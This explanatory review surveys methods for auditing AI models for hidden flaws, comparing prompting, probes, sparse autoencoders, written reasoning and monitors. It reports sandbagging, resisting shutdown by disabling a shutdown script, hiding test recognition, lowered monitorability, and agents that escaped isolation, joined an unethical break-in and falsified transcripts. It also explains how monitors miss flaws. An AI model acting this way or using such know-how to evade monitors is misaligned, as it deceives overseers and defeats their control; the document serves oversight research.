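A tool that works on one hidden objective may fail on another. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. They implanted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. According to their summary, the document-trained models confessed in response to about 51 per cent of test prompts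 before they were trained not to, and about 2 per cent after training with the stronger method.

An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each tool. It finished each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Texts for the model to continue, written in bulk by a helper model | 58.0% |
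| Prompts that make the model write as the user, from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Opening words forced on the model's replies, from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of a standard automated audit | 30.9% |
| Steering of the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need only the model's outputs. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, and the better white-box tools helped only with some models. The five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average on document-trained models with the weaker protection against confessing, but lowered it by almost four points on models with the stronger protection. No prompting or white-box tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group, conversation-trained models with the stronger protection.

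Individual behaviours give a more direct comparison. One set of models criticised AI regulation, but only when specific laws came up. In 16 attempts per tool on a document-trained version, the agent found this behaviour once with chat alone, 8 times with a sparse autoencoder, 14 times with activation oracles (models that answer questions about activations) and 15 times with the best prompting tools. Other models praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed them and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the agent find this. But when a helper model had these models write as the user, they wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent used this clue to reach the right answer in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

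Giving the auditing agent good tools didn't reliably make it better at finding flaws. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Steering models towards honesty produced false confessions, which wasted the agent's time. For the models that cheated at programming, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

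Shenoy and colleagues report a 59 per cent success rate with the introspection adapter, compared with 53 per cent for the next best tool and 44 per cent for the best white-box tool in their comparison. The current version of AuditBench reports 58 per cent for text completion with a helper, so the adapter's lead may be only about one percentage point.

None of these rates measures false alarms. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, the agent was told to look for one, and nine wrong guesses carried no penalty.

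### A contest that included sound models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) also measured false alarms. Sandbagging means hiding an ability by performing badly on a test, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three had only harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell the two groups apart.

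The auditors caught one of the two sandbaggers but also accused all three sound models. This gives an advantage of −0.5 (1/2 minus 3/3), whereas accusing nobody would have given 0. Taylor and colleagues attribute this result to the auditors relying too much on transcripts and prompting. Oddities made the sound models look suspicious, and the sandbaggers had learned to imitate the answers of a real weaker model.

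Probes for deception did better and correctly flagged one sandbagger on many of the tests. But the oddities also triggered the probes, and the auditors had no good way to tell which readings to trust. In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Training on one correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full ability, but it sometimes improved sound models as well. With so few models and one team of auditors, the results can't establish a general ranking of the methods.

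Shenoy and colleagues later applied an introspection adapter to the two sandbaggers. With the adapter, 33.0 per cent of the sandbaggers' responses included a claim of some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8 per cent for similar models that don't sandbag. None of the sandbaggers' responses named the specific tests involved. The adapter's training had included other models that needed a password to answer correctly, which is a fairly similar flaw.

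### What models write in their reasoning and in their answers

The easiest comparison for language models that reason in writing is between the reasoning and the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints of six kinds, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint.

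| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

A monitor that read only the answers would find a trace of the hint in about 33 per cent of these cases, and one that read only the reasoning would find it in about 88 per cent. Reading the answers as well as the reasoning would add just 48 cases.

The gap varied greatly between models. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 19.6 per cent of cases, and Step-3.5-Flash did so in 94.7 per cent, although some of its outputs were cut short. GPT-OSS-120B did not mention the hint in any of its 819 answers. The gap also varied with the kind of hint. Models that followed the professor said so in both the reasoning and the answer in 58.8 per cent of cases. With the leaked answer key and similar hints, models mentioned the hint only in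 the reasoning in 62.7 per cent of cases.

These percentages measure how often the hint left a visible trace, which is not enough to detect the flaw. The keywords include common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can occur for other reasons. A model that considers the professor's opinion and rejects it will also write "professor", so a detector based on these words would flag many sound answers. Young also counted a case as influenced if the model gave the suggested wrong answer, so the 11.8 per cent may include mistakes the model would have made without the hint.

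### Recognising a test inside and saying so

Evaluation awareness allows a similar comparison between activations and outputs. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) gave 11 open models 400 items, half describing tests of a model and half describing real use, and asked them which kind each item was. Manek also measured how well a probe on the models' activations separated the same items.

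The probe results are AUC values, which measure ranking, so they can't be set directly beside the percentage of correct answers. If the probe's scores for the two kinds of item form bell curves of equal width, the best accuracy it can reach is

accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The third column below uses this formula and is only a rough guide.

| Model | Probe AUC | Approximate probe accuracy | Accuracy when asked |
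|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

In the small Llama and Qwen models, probes on the activations separate tests from real use fairly well, while the models' own answers are no better than guessing. In Gemma 2 2B, asking the model works better than probing its activations. The Llama 1B result is shaky because only 60 per cent of that model's answers were usable.

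The comparison also favours the probe because Manek reports the best layer for each model, which a monitor couldn't identify without labelled items. That layer is near the end of the network in Qwen 3B and at the beginning in Qwen 14B. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly and make it available sooner. But Qwen 14B's best layer is only 2 per cent of the way through the network, where the model has barely begun to combine words, so the probe may be detecting typical wording. In that case, the activations wouldn't show that the model recognised a test.

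### Moral answers from reasoning that nobody can read

Continuous-thought models reason by feeding activation vectors back into the network instead of writing words, so their reasoning has no written level to examine. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained such a model from GPT-2, a small language model, on 10,000 stories about social situations. One trigger in the prompt was meant to start immoral reasoning, and a second allowed that reasoning to affect the answer.

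| Triggers in the prompt | Moral answers |
|---|---|
| None | 94.2% |
| First only | 91.7% |
| Second only | 93.8% |
| Both | 12.4% |

With the first trigger alone, the model looks almost normal. A monitor that flagged every immoral answer would have an advantage of only 0.025. Ramjee trained probes to tell prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the second, then tested them on prompts with only the first trigger or no trigger. On the first reasoning vector, the probe was 89.4 per cent accurate, an advantage of about 0.79. By the sixth vector, accuracy had fallen to 58.3 per cent.

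Ramjee concludes that the model plans something immoral and then suppresses it. The design rules out that the probe detects the second trigger, but it may be detecting the first, which appears in every positive example and no negative example in both training and testing. The falling accuracy could then mean that the trace of the first trigger fades as the model reasons. A control model with a meaningless trigger would help to decide between these explanations. Even if the probe only detects the first trigger, the activations reveal a state in which one more trigger produces harmful answers, and the outputs hardly show that state.

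### A love of cats learned from numbers

A flaw is sometimes invisible in the training data. Researchers discovered in 2025 that one language model can pass a preference to another through lists of numbers, an effect they call subliminal learning. One version of Qwen 2.5 7B acquired a preference for cats this way. Its training data contains only numbers, but someone who talks to the model can notice the preference if animals come up.

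Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found the preference without asking about animals. They ran 10,000 random web texts through the model before and after the training on numbers and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

δ_j = average of (activation after training − activation before training) at token j.

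They then had the model translate this difference into likely words, and "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the top ten. They also added the difference to the model's activations while it wrote a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and the joke featured a cosy coffee for cat lovers. An agent that received this information correctly identified the preference.

Across 33 models with various kinds of special training, agents with such information were more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat, and over 30 times better at the details. The method needs the original model for comparison, but nobody has to suspect beforehand what has changed.

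Harmful training can also use data that looks harmless. Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to answer encrypted harmful requests with encrypted harmful replies, using data that was either harmless or unreadable. The models behaved normally in plain language. The researchers then used an introspection adapter, with five guesses per run, and identified the loss of refusals in 57.8 per cent of runs. They identified it at least once for seven of the nine ciphers, although the adapter's output never mentioned a cipher.

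### Whether planted flaws are too easy to find

Minder and colleagues warn that tests on deliberately flawed models, including their own, may overstate how well white-box tools work. The difference in activations appeared even on unrelated text, which suggests that the models had overfitted to whatever all their training examples had in common. When the researchers removed this difference, the models did worse on the special training data and better on other text. Mixing unrelated examples into the training mostly eliminated the difference, though the models sometimes learned the intended behaviour less well as a result. A flaw that develops during a model's broad, varied training may leave no such difference to detect.

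The AuditBench results fit this objection. White-box tools helped most with models trained only on documents about the planted behaviour, and hardly at all with models whose training conversations were half ordinary. But the best prompting tools also helped most with the document-trained models. Narrow training therefore seems to make flaws easier to find in both a model's internals and its behaviour, and probably distorts the tools' success rates more than their ranking.

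Shenoy and colleagues also tested whether their adapter might detect only recent additions to a model. When they implanted two behaviours after training the adapter, it reported them in 22 and 26 per cent of answers. When the behaviours were already present during the adapter's training, the rates fell to 8 and 10 per cent. Flaws from a model's original training would also be present before the adapter is trained.

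The most direct test used behaviours nobody had planted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an automated system search ordinary transcripts for unexpected behaviour and run experiments to explain it. In one case, a model wrote a faulty random-number function because its parameters had misleading names. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour, using either the transcript alone or the transcript with the help of a verbalizer, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder.

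None of the three tools improved the predictions, although each had helped in earlier contests on deliberately flawed models. Their output usually included both the suspected cause and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never indicated that one led to the other. The task was to diagnose odd behaviour the predictor already knew about, so the result doesn't show that the tools fail to detect such behaviour in the first place. Most of the behaviours were also simple, and a model may represent its reasons more clearly when it does something more complex, such as writing code to fool a grader. Karvonen and colleagues still advise treating causal claims from such tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them.

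## How oversight should choose among the levels

No overseer can apply every tool to every model, and contests between auditors haven't produced a ranking of tools that holds for all flaws. Researchers have instead proposed general policies for where to look. Some would start with a network's smallest components, some with its high-level representations, and some with whichever method needs the fewest resources. Others would study several levels together.

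### Begin at the lowest level

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues for trying to understand neural networks completely. With its starting assumption spelled out, the argument is:

1. A network's weights and activations produce everything it does, so a full account of them would include every flaw.
2. A model's behaviour often fits several explanations, such as scheming or an innocent mistake, and the mechanism can show which is right.
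3. A safeguard is more likely to keep working on future models if its developers understand why it works.

The essay supports premise 2 with a comparison from programming. A programmer who adds print statements to a faulty program learns a little from each run, but a debugger shows the program's internal state and can expose many wrong assumptions at once.

The essay also reports progress since 2022, when researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. Newer circuits explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand one in a day. But these circuits come from models that researchers trained from scratch to be easy to interpret, not from models in general use. The essay concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest available tests.

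One objection, in a reply published with the essay, is that no person can hold all the detail in a large model. Being certain of the answer to even one question would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it. Premise 1 therefore remains true but is of little use to an overseer until the account of the model is nearly complete. Current circuit methods, as Barez and colleagues note, mostly explain one token at a time. The reply still supports the research because the results may carry over to very different future systems. It seems right to value the research for that long-term benefit, and not as a rule for where to look for a flaw today.

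### One function in many components

A low-level monitor may also watch the wrong components. Philosophers call a mental state such as pain multiply realizable if creatures with very different nervous systems can have it. Functions in a neural network can be multiply realizable too, since different components can perform the same function.

Suppose a model produces 60 per cent of its deceptive answers through circuit A and the rest through circuit B. A monitor that watches only circuit A can catch at most 60 per cent of the deceptive answers, however accurately it reads that circuit. If an update to the model shifts all the deception to circuit B, the monitor catches none of it, even though the model deceives people as often as before.

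In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found that the field's own criteria did not pick out a single explanation for a given behaviour in any of their experiments. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. So a monitor built on one satisfactory explanation may be tracking only one of several candidates.

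The objection applies most clearly to monitors that watch a short list of components, since a complete account of the network would include both circuits. It also applies above the level of circuits. Méloux and colleagues found that a single algorithm could match different subspaces of a network's activations, so a probe that reads one direction may have the same problem. The objection applies less to outputs, because both circuits in the example produce the same deceptive answer.

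### Work from high-level representations

Hendrycks and Hiscott reject the low-level approach in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Their argument has four premises:

1. Large networks are complex systems, whose important properties come from countless weak connections and don't appear in any single part.
2. Scientists study complex systems by starting with large-scale patterns. Meteorologists, for example, don't trace individual molecules.
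3. An explanation of terabytes of weights that is short enough for a person to grasp must omit unusual cases, and risks often arise in those cases.
4. More than a decade of research on neurons and circuits has produced almost no lasting results.

They conclude that overseers should work with representations, which are patterns of activity across many neurons, and that the field should put fewer resources into circuits. They note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any one part. They also cite a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

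Critics dispute premise 4. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists improvements that came from interpretability, including a leading image classifier in 2013 and better designs for some language models. These examples show that the research has helped make models more capable, but not that it helps detect flaws. Anthropic's later use of features and attribution graphs in pre-release audits is better evidence against premise 4.

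Premise 3 is also a problem for Hendrycks and Hiscott's own proposal. A single direction for "honesty" is a much shorter description than a circuit, so it presumably omits even more unusual cases. Their argument gives good reasons to doubt that circuits will soon explain models completely, but weaker reasons to think that representations will reveal the rare failures that circuits miss.

### Start with the cheapest method that works

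Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and found that improving their technical scores taught it little about whether they were useful. Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explains the policy that the team then adopted:

1. Researchers can easily mistake interesting work for progress, so they need a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for the real goal.
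2. On such tasks, simple methods often do as well as complex ones or better.
3. Complex methods are expensive to apply to the largest models.

Researchers should start with methods such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, and use more complex methods only if these fail.

The team tried this on a model that seemed to resist being shut down. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that it would shut down before finishing them. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. The result fits that explanation well, although a clear order might also override a mild preference for finishing the work.

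*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also describes a case that required access to activations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but it often recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction that represented being tested from its activations, its misalignment rate rose to about 8 per cent. The direction came from a simple difference between prompts, and sparse autoencoders didn't provide a better one.

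The weak point of this policy is the proxy task. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the policy but warns that the harder researchers optimise for a proxy, the more it tends to drift from the goal. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such statements but miss strategic deception. An overseer also can't build a proxy task for a flaw that nobody has imagined.

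### Let the levels constrain each other

He and colleagues, who organise their proposal around Marr's three levels, recommend studying a system at several of them:

1. Each level contributes something that the others don't.
2. Accounts of the same system at different levels must be consistent, so each account limits what can be true at the other levels.
3. If two accounts conflict, at least one needs further investigation.

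Knowing what problem a system solves narrows the search for its algorithm, and knowing its components rules out algorithms they couldn't run. In an example from He and colleagues, flocking birds follow rules such as steering towards the average heading of their neighbours. Nobody could discover such a rule by examining one bird.

Such a constraint helped explain why Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a tool result. The features alone suggested a plan to deceive, but the attribution graph pointed to a more innocent cause.

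He et al. concede that covering all the levels in one study may not be feasible, and the obvious problem with their policy is the resources it requires. Findings at one level may also do little to narrow the possibilities at another. If many circuits can carry out the same algorithm, an auditor who knows the algorithm still doesn't know which circuit to examine. Agreement between levels is weak evidence if the tools share errors.

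For an overseer who has to inspect a model this month, the most sensible of the four policies is to start with the methods that take the least work. This fits the auditing results, in which bulk prompting often did as well as tools with access to activations. Examining a second level is worth the extra work when the first method produces ambiguous results or there is a specific reason to distrust it.

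### What decides a particular case

The choice of level depends heavily on whether the overseer already knows what to look for. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's work, Nanda describes experience that supports using sparse autoencoders for unknown concepts and simpler tools, such as probes and steering, for known ones.

Access often determines which level of description an overseer can use, before any other criterion applies. An outside auditor may see only a model's answers, because developers worry that rivals could train their own models on the full reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* describes one exception, a pilot assessment in which developers gave METR the raw reasoning of internal models under agreed terms.

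Some levels take far more work to examine than others. At one hour per attribution graph, explaining one token in each of 10,000 runs would take a person more than five years, while a language model can read the reasoning from all the runs. But the work a method requires also depends on what a team has already built. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends treating attribution graphs as a standard tool for teams that already have the necessary transcoders.

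An overseer should also ask what repairs a finding would make possible. A classifier's outputs can show that it confuses profession with gender, but researchers used the list of features in its circuit to decide which ones to switch off. In the shutdown case, the written reasoning was enough because it pointed to a conflict that a clearer prompt could remove.

Overseers have to apply these criteria again to each new model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* treats monitorability as a property of both the monitor and the model it watches. A stronger monitor may extract more information from the same text, and a new model's text may contain less useful information. OpenAI reported such a change in the model in September 2026. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes a decrease in the extent to which the model's reasoning "contains incriminating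 information about the model's misbehavior". Written reasoning could therefore be the best level to inspect in one model but a poor choice in its successor.

### Two monitors on 10,000 runs

False alarms matter most when flaws are rare. Suppose that 10 of a model's 10,000 runs are flawed, and that a monitor that reads the written reasoning catches 6 of them while one that reads activations catches 5. Each also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the 9,990 sound runs, or about 100 runs.

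If an overseer investigates every run that either monitor flags, the number of flawed runs caught depends on how far the monitors' misses overlap:

- If the activation monitor's 5 catches are all among the reasoning monitor's 6, it adds nothing and the total stays at 6.
- If the misses are independent, the chance that both monitors miss a flawed run is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so together they catch 8 on average.
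- If the monitors complement each other fully, the activation monitor catches all 4 runs that the reasoning monitor missed, and the total is 10.

Suppose two monitors each wrongly flag 1% of sound runs, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them flags a given sound run is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, so an overseer who investigates every run that either monitor flags should expect about 199 false alarms in 9,990 sound runs. The overseer could instead investigate only the runs that both monitors flag.

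| Rule for an alarm, with independent errors | Flawed runs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning monitor alone | 6 | 100 | 5.7% | 0.59 |
| Activation monitor alone | 5 | 100 | 4.8% | 0.49 |
| Either monitor | 8 | 199 | 3.9% | 0.78 |
| Both monitors | 3 | 1 | 75% | 0.30 |

Adding the activation monitor to the reasoning monitor catches 2 more flawed runs but raises about 99 more false alarms. This is worthwhile if a flawed run could cause a disaster and an investigation takes a minute, but not if the flaw is trivial and an investigation takes a day. The advantage is highest when either monitor can raise an alarm, but it doesn't reflect how much harm a flawed run could do or how long an investigation takes.

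Overseers rarely know how much the monitors' misses overlap, and ten known flawed runs are too few to measure the overlap precisely. Even if the monitors' errors are unrelated, chance alone would make the total 7 or 9 almost as often as 8. Misses probably overlap less between monitors that read different levels than between two tools that read the same activations, and this is the best argument for adding a second level. The argument fails if both levels lack the same information.

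An overseer can also use the monitors in sequence. The reasoning monitor flags about 106 runs, and the overseer can then use a slower method, such as tracing circuits, to separate the real cases from the false alarms. This reduces the slower work by about 99 per cent, but the overseer still misses the 4 flawed runs that the reasoning monitor did not flag.

### Keeping some levels out of training

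Training a model against a monitor can remove the signal the monitor relies on without removing the flaw. An overseer therefore needs to know whether developers have trained on the level the monitor uses, and how well the monitor did in past tests.

Mowshowitz (2025) takes the strictest position in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, arguing that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on how the model produced it or on what their inspection tools show. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, takes a milder position in its *Issue Brief* (2026), which recommends that developers avoid training written reasoning to "look nice", other things being equal. The brief also declines to recommend publishing the reasoning, since public attention could push companies to tidy it up. It acknowledges that the benefits of supervising a model's reasoning steps might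 outweigh the loss of monitorability.

*It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* questions whether internals should be off limits. All training puts pressure on some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and the essay's author sees no fundamental reason to accept this for outputs but forbid it for activations. Some goals may also be easier to specify using internals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason and not only because someone is watching. It also isn't settled that tools for reading internals are good enough to serve as an independent check, and the author doesn't yet trust any lie detector for language models.

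Critics reply that safety researchers need interpretability as a held-out test set, like exam questions that students haven't seen. Both sides can accept experiments on small models, which are mainly what the essay asks for. The case for keeping at least one level out of training is stronger for models that companies will deploy, because a developer can train on that level later, but undoing that training may mean going back to an earlier version of the model.

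Some proposals lie between a ban and free use. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) trains a small Google model with one set of probes and holds out others to test whether they can still detect toxic content afterwards. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) tries to make written reasoning easier to monitor without giving the model feedback from any monitor. It requires that the training not make the model better at manipulating its reasoning, but acknowledges that no training objective can guarantee this.

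Banning direct training on a level doesn't fully protect it. Training on outputs can change the written reasoning, and a new model may inherit an older model's habits if developers train it on that model's text. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* warns that these effects could matter more than a small amount of accidental grading.

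### What developers disclose

The review concerns an accident at OpenAI in which the programs that graded several models' work during training could see the models' reasoning. OpenAI used the affected grader in 1.5 per cent of training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grades and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant. Redwood, a safety research organisation, judged that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern it would otherwise have had. The tests could rule out a large effect, but not a small one on rare statements, such as mentions of a misaligned goal.

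Anthropic has had similar accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, about 8 per cent of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview exposed its reasoning to the training signal. This was at least the second independent incident at the company. Because of it, we can't assume that training left the model's text unaffected in the cases where its activations referred to a grader and its text did not, though the accident doesn't show that training caused the omission.

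Outsiders know about these accidents because the companies disclosed them. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers regularly report five things: outside access to the reasoning and relevant details of the model's design, how readable the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitors, and how much the reasoning adds to watching actions alone. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none reported all five, although each item had been reported by at least one company. None of the five directly covers whether graders saw the reasoning, but comparing faithfulness before and after the later stages of training could reveal some of the resulting damage.

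OpenAI has promised to publish monitorability results for future frontier reasoning models as long as this kind of monitoring remains important to its safety strategy, and it has released test data and code that other companies can use. But disclosure has limits, since OpenAI reported the decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability and released the model anyway. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* lists monitoring of full runs, including the reasoning, among the company's internal protections, so OpenAI still relies partly on a level at which its own tests show monitoring is getting weaker.

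Competition makes restraint harder. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls the cost to a developer of keeping a model monitorable the "monitorability tax" and suggests that agreements or laws may be necessary if it is high. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report roughly how much step-by-step computation each advanced model can do without writing anything down. Outside experts would check the reports, which would cover internal prototypes as well as released models. This would give some warning before a new design made written reasoning less useful, whereas companies usually publish a system card with the finished model.

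### Where to look first

The table uses these criteria to suggest which level to start with for each main kind of flaw. It assumes that the overseer has the necessary access and that developers haven't trained on the level in question. The clearest case for starting with activations is a model that recognises a test without saying so. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools found unstated suspicions of being tested in about 29 per cent of Mythos Preview's test transcripts. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure of 7.6 per cent for single turns, because one transcript can contain many turns.

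| Kind of flaw | Level to inspect first | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|
| An image classifier relies on a tag or border in a fixed place | Input parts, with heatmaps compared across many images | Add or remove the signal and compare the answers |
| An image classifier relies on a known signal with no fixed place, such as colour | Outputs on edited images | Test the concept in the activations |
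| An image classifier relies on an object that nobody has suspected | Concepts, using features found without labels | Check whether the classifier uses each suspicious feature |
| A language model has a hidden habit or bias | Outputs, with many varied prompts | Look for a common cause in the activations or training data |
| A language model cheats in a way that takes long planning | Written reasoning, read together with the actions | Compare the model's claims with the evidence it saw |
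| A passing remark sways a choice between reasonable options | Outputs with and without the remark | Check whether the written reasoning mentions it |
| A model recognises a test but doesn't say so | Activations | Suppress the recognition and see whether behaviour changes |
| A model's explanation is plausible but doesn't match its method | Circuits, for a few important examples | Change the suspected components and observe the answer |
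| A model misbehaves for an unclear reason | Written reasoning | Change the prompt, then trace the circuit if the cause is still unclear |

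## Whether a flaw can be undetectable at every level

A monitor that misses a flaw at one level can try another, and most of the documented flaws did show up somewhere. It is tempting to conclude that no flaw could escape every level. The argument for this is short:

1. A model's weights, its input and its random seed (the number that settles any random choices) fix everything it does.
2. A flaw is a property of what the model does.
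3. The monitor has the weights.
4. A monitor can find anything that is present in the weights.

If all four premises were true, every flaw would be detectable at some level, if necessary by working directly from the weights. Premise 1 is very nearly true, but each of the others is false in some cases.

### What fixes a model's behaviour

Premise 1 needs two small corrections. Computers round their intermediate results, so the order of additions can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each sum is rounded down, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. Chips that do many additions in parallel don't always do them in the same order, so a model may occasionally pick a different token even with the same seed. An overseer can prevent this by keeping the order the same.

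"Input" also has to include everything the model reads, not just the user's request. An agent may read web pages, tool results and messages from other programs. The weights determine how it would react to each of these, but not which ones it will receive.

### Flaws that depend on a norm or on the world

A flaw is a violation of a stated norm, and the norm is usually not in the model, so even a complete description of the Pinball agent wouldn't be enough to tell whether it is flawed.

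Whether a model is flawed can also depend on facts about the world. Suppose a medical model recommends 10 milligrams of a drug, as the current guideline does. A new trial then shows that this dose is dangerous, and the guideline drops to 5. The model is now flawed, but its weights, activations, circuits and written reasoning have not changed. A monitor with access only to these will raise an alarm equally often before and after the guideline changes, so its advantage is zero at every level, however much computing power it has.

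A monitor that also has the new guideline can detect the flaw with one question. So we can keep premise 2 if we redefine a flaw as a property of the model's behaviour together with a norm and the relevant facts, and give the monitor all three. This works in the drug example once the trial is over. Before the trial, the dose may have been just as dangerous, but nobody had the fact that would have shown this.

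### Flaws of many agents together

Some flaws exist in a group of models but not in any single member. Suppose two online shops let programs set their prices. Shop A's program charges 1 per cent less than shop B. Shop B has better reviews, so its program charges 10 per cent more than shop A. Each round of updates multiplies both prices by 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.089, so after 30 rounds they are about 13 times as high. Either program would behave sensibly against a competitor with fixed prices. Someone monitoring only one program can't tell whether it is part of a price spiral, even with access to all its weights, but someone monitoring both can find out by multiplying 0.99 by 1.10.

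METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a real case with far more agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.

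A single transcript would often have revealed a serious problem. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. Even a well-behaved agent's transcript could have revealed the problem. METR describes one agent that refused to take part and, in its reasoning, called another agent's activity malicious.

But no single transcript would have shown what the group was doing. One agent coordinated others and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents it assigned work to often passed parts of it on, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own task, because the results would help the others. Someone who saw only such an agent's actions might have mistaken the run for an ordinary failure.

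To reconstruct the story, the investigators had to trace messages back to the agents that wrote and read them. Short extracts were hard to interpret without a lot of context. The investigators first thought a recurring term referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. The coordinator's transcript would probably have come closest to revealing the plan, but an overseer wouldn't have known which of the 1,200 transcripts to open, and many ran to millions of tokens.

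The wrongdoing in the break-in was visible in hundreds of places in the agents' written reasoning, so the case differs from that of the two shops, where every member looks sound. Its scale and organisation could be seen only by describing the whole group. For example, the agents together reached milestones that METR thinks a single agent probably could not have reached. Even the combined record had faults, because agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though as far as METR could tell they did so only in small tests.

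### What tests of behaviour can't settle

Premise 3 is false for many outside auditors, who can question a model but not inspect its weights. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a limit on what these auditors can conclude.

The paper illustrates the problem using agents that must cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has blue guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but in real use only half the bridges have them. Three different agents pass every test. A robust agent avoids the lava everywhere. A fragile agent finds its way by the guardrails and fails without them. A conditional agent crosses carefully when it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a dangerous shortcut to save steps.

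The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The tests cover only a finite set of situations.
- Models can respond to signs that they are being tested.
- Two possible models act identically in every tested situation but differently in others.

It concludes that no test of behaviour within that set can tell the two models apart. To prove this, Santos-Grueiro writes out the probability of a test transcript h in which the evaluator sends messages o₁, o₂ and so on and the model responds with actions a₁, a₂ and so on:

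P(h) = Σ_z P(z) × Π_i [P(o_i | earlier steps) × π(a_i | earlier steps, o_i, z)].
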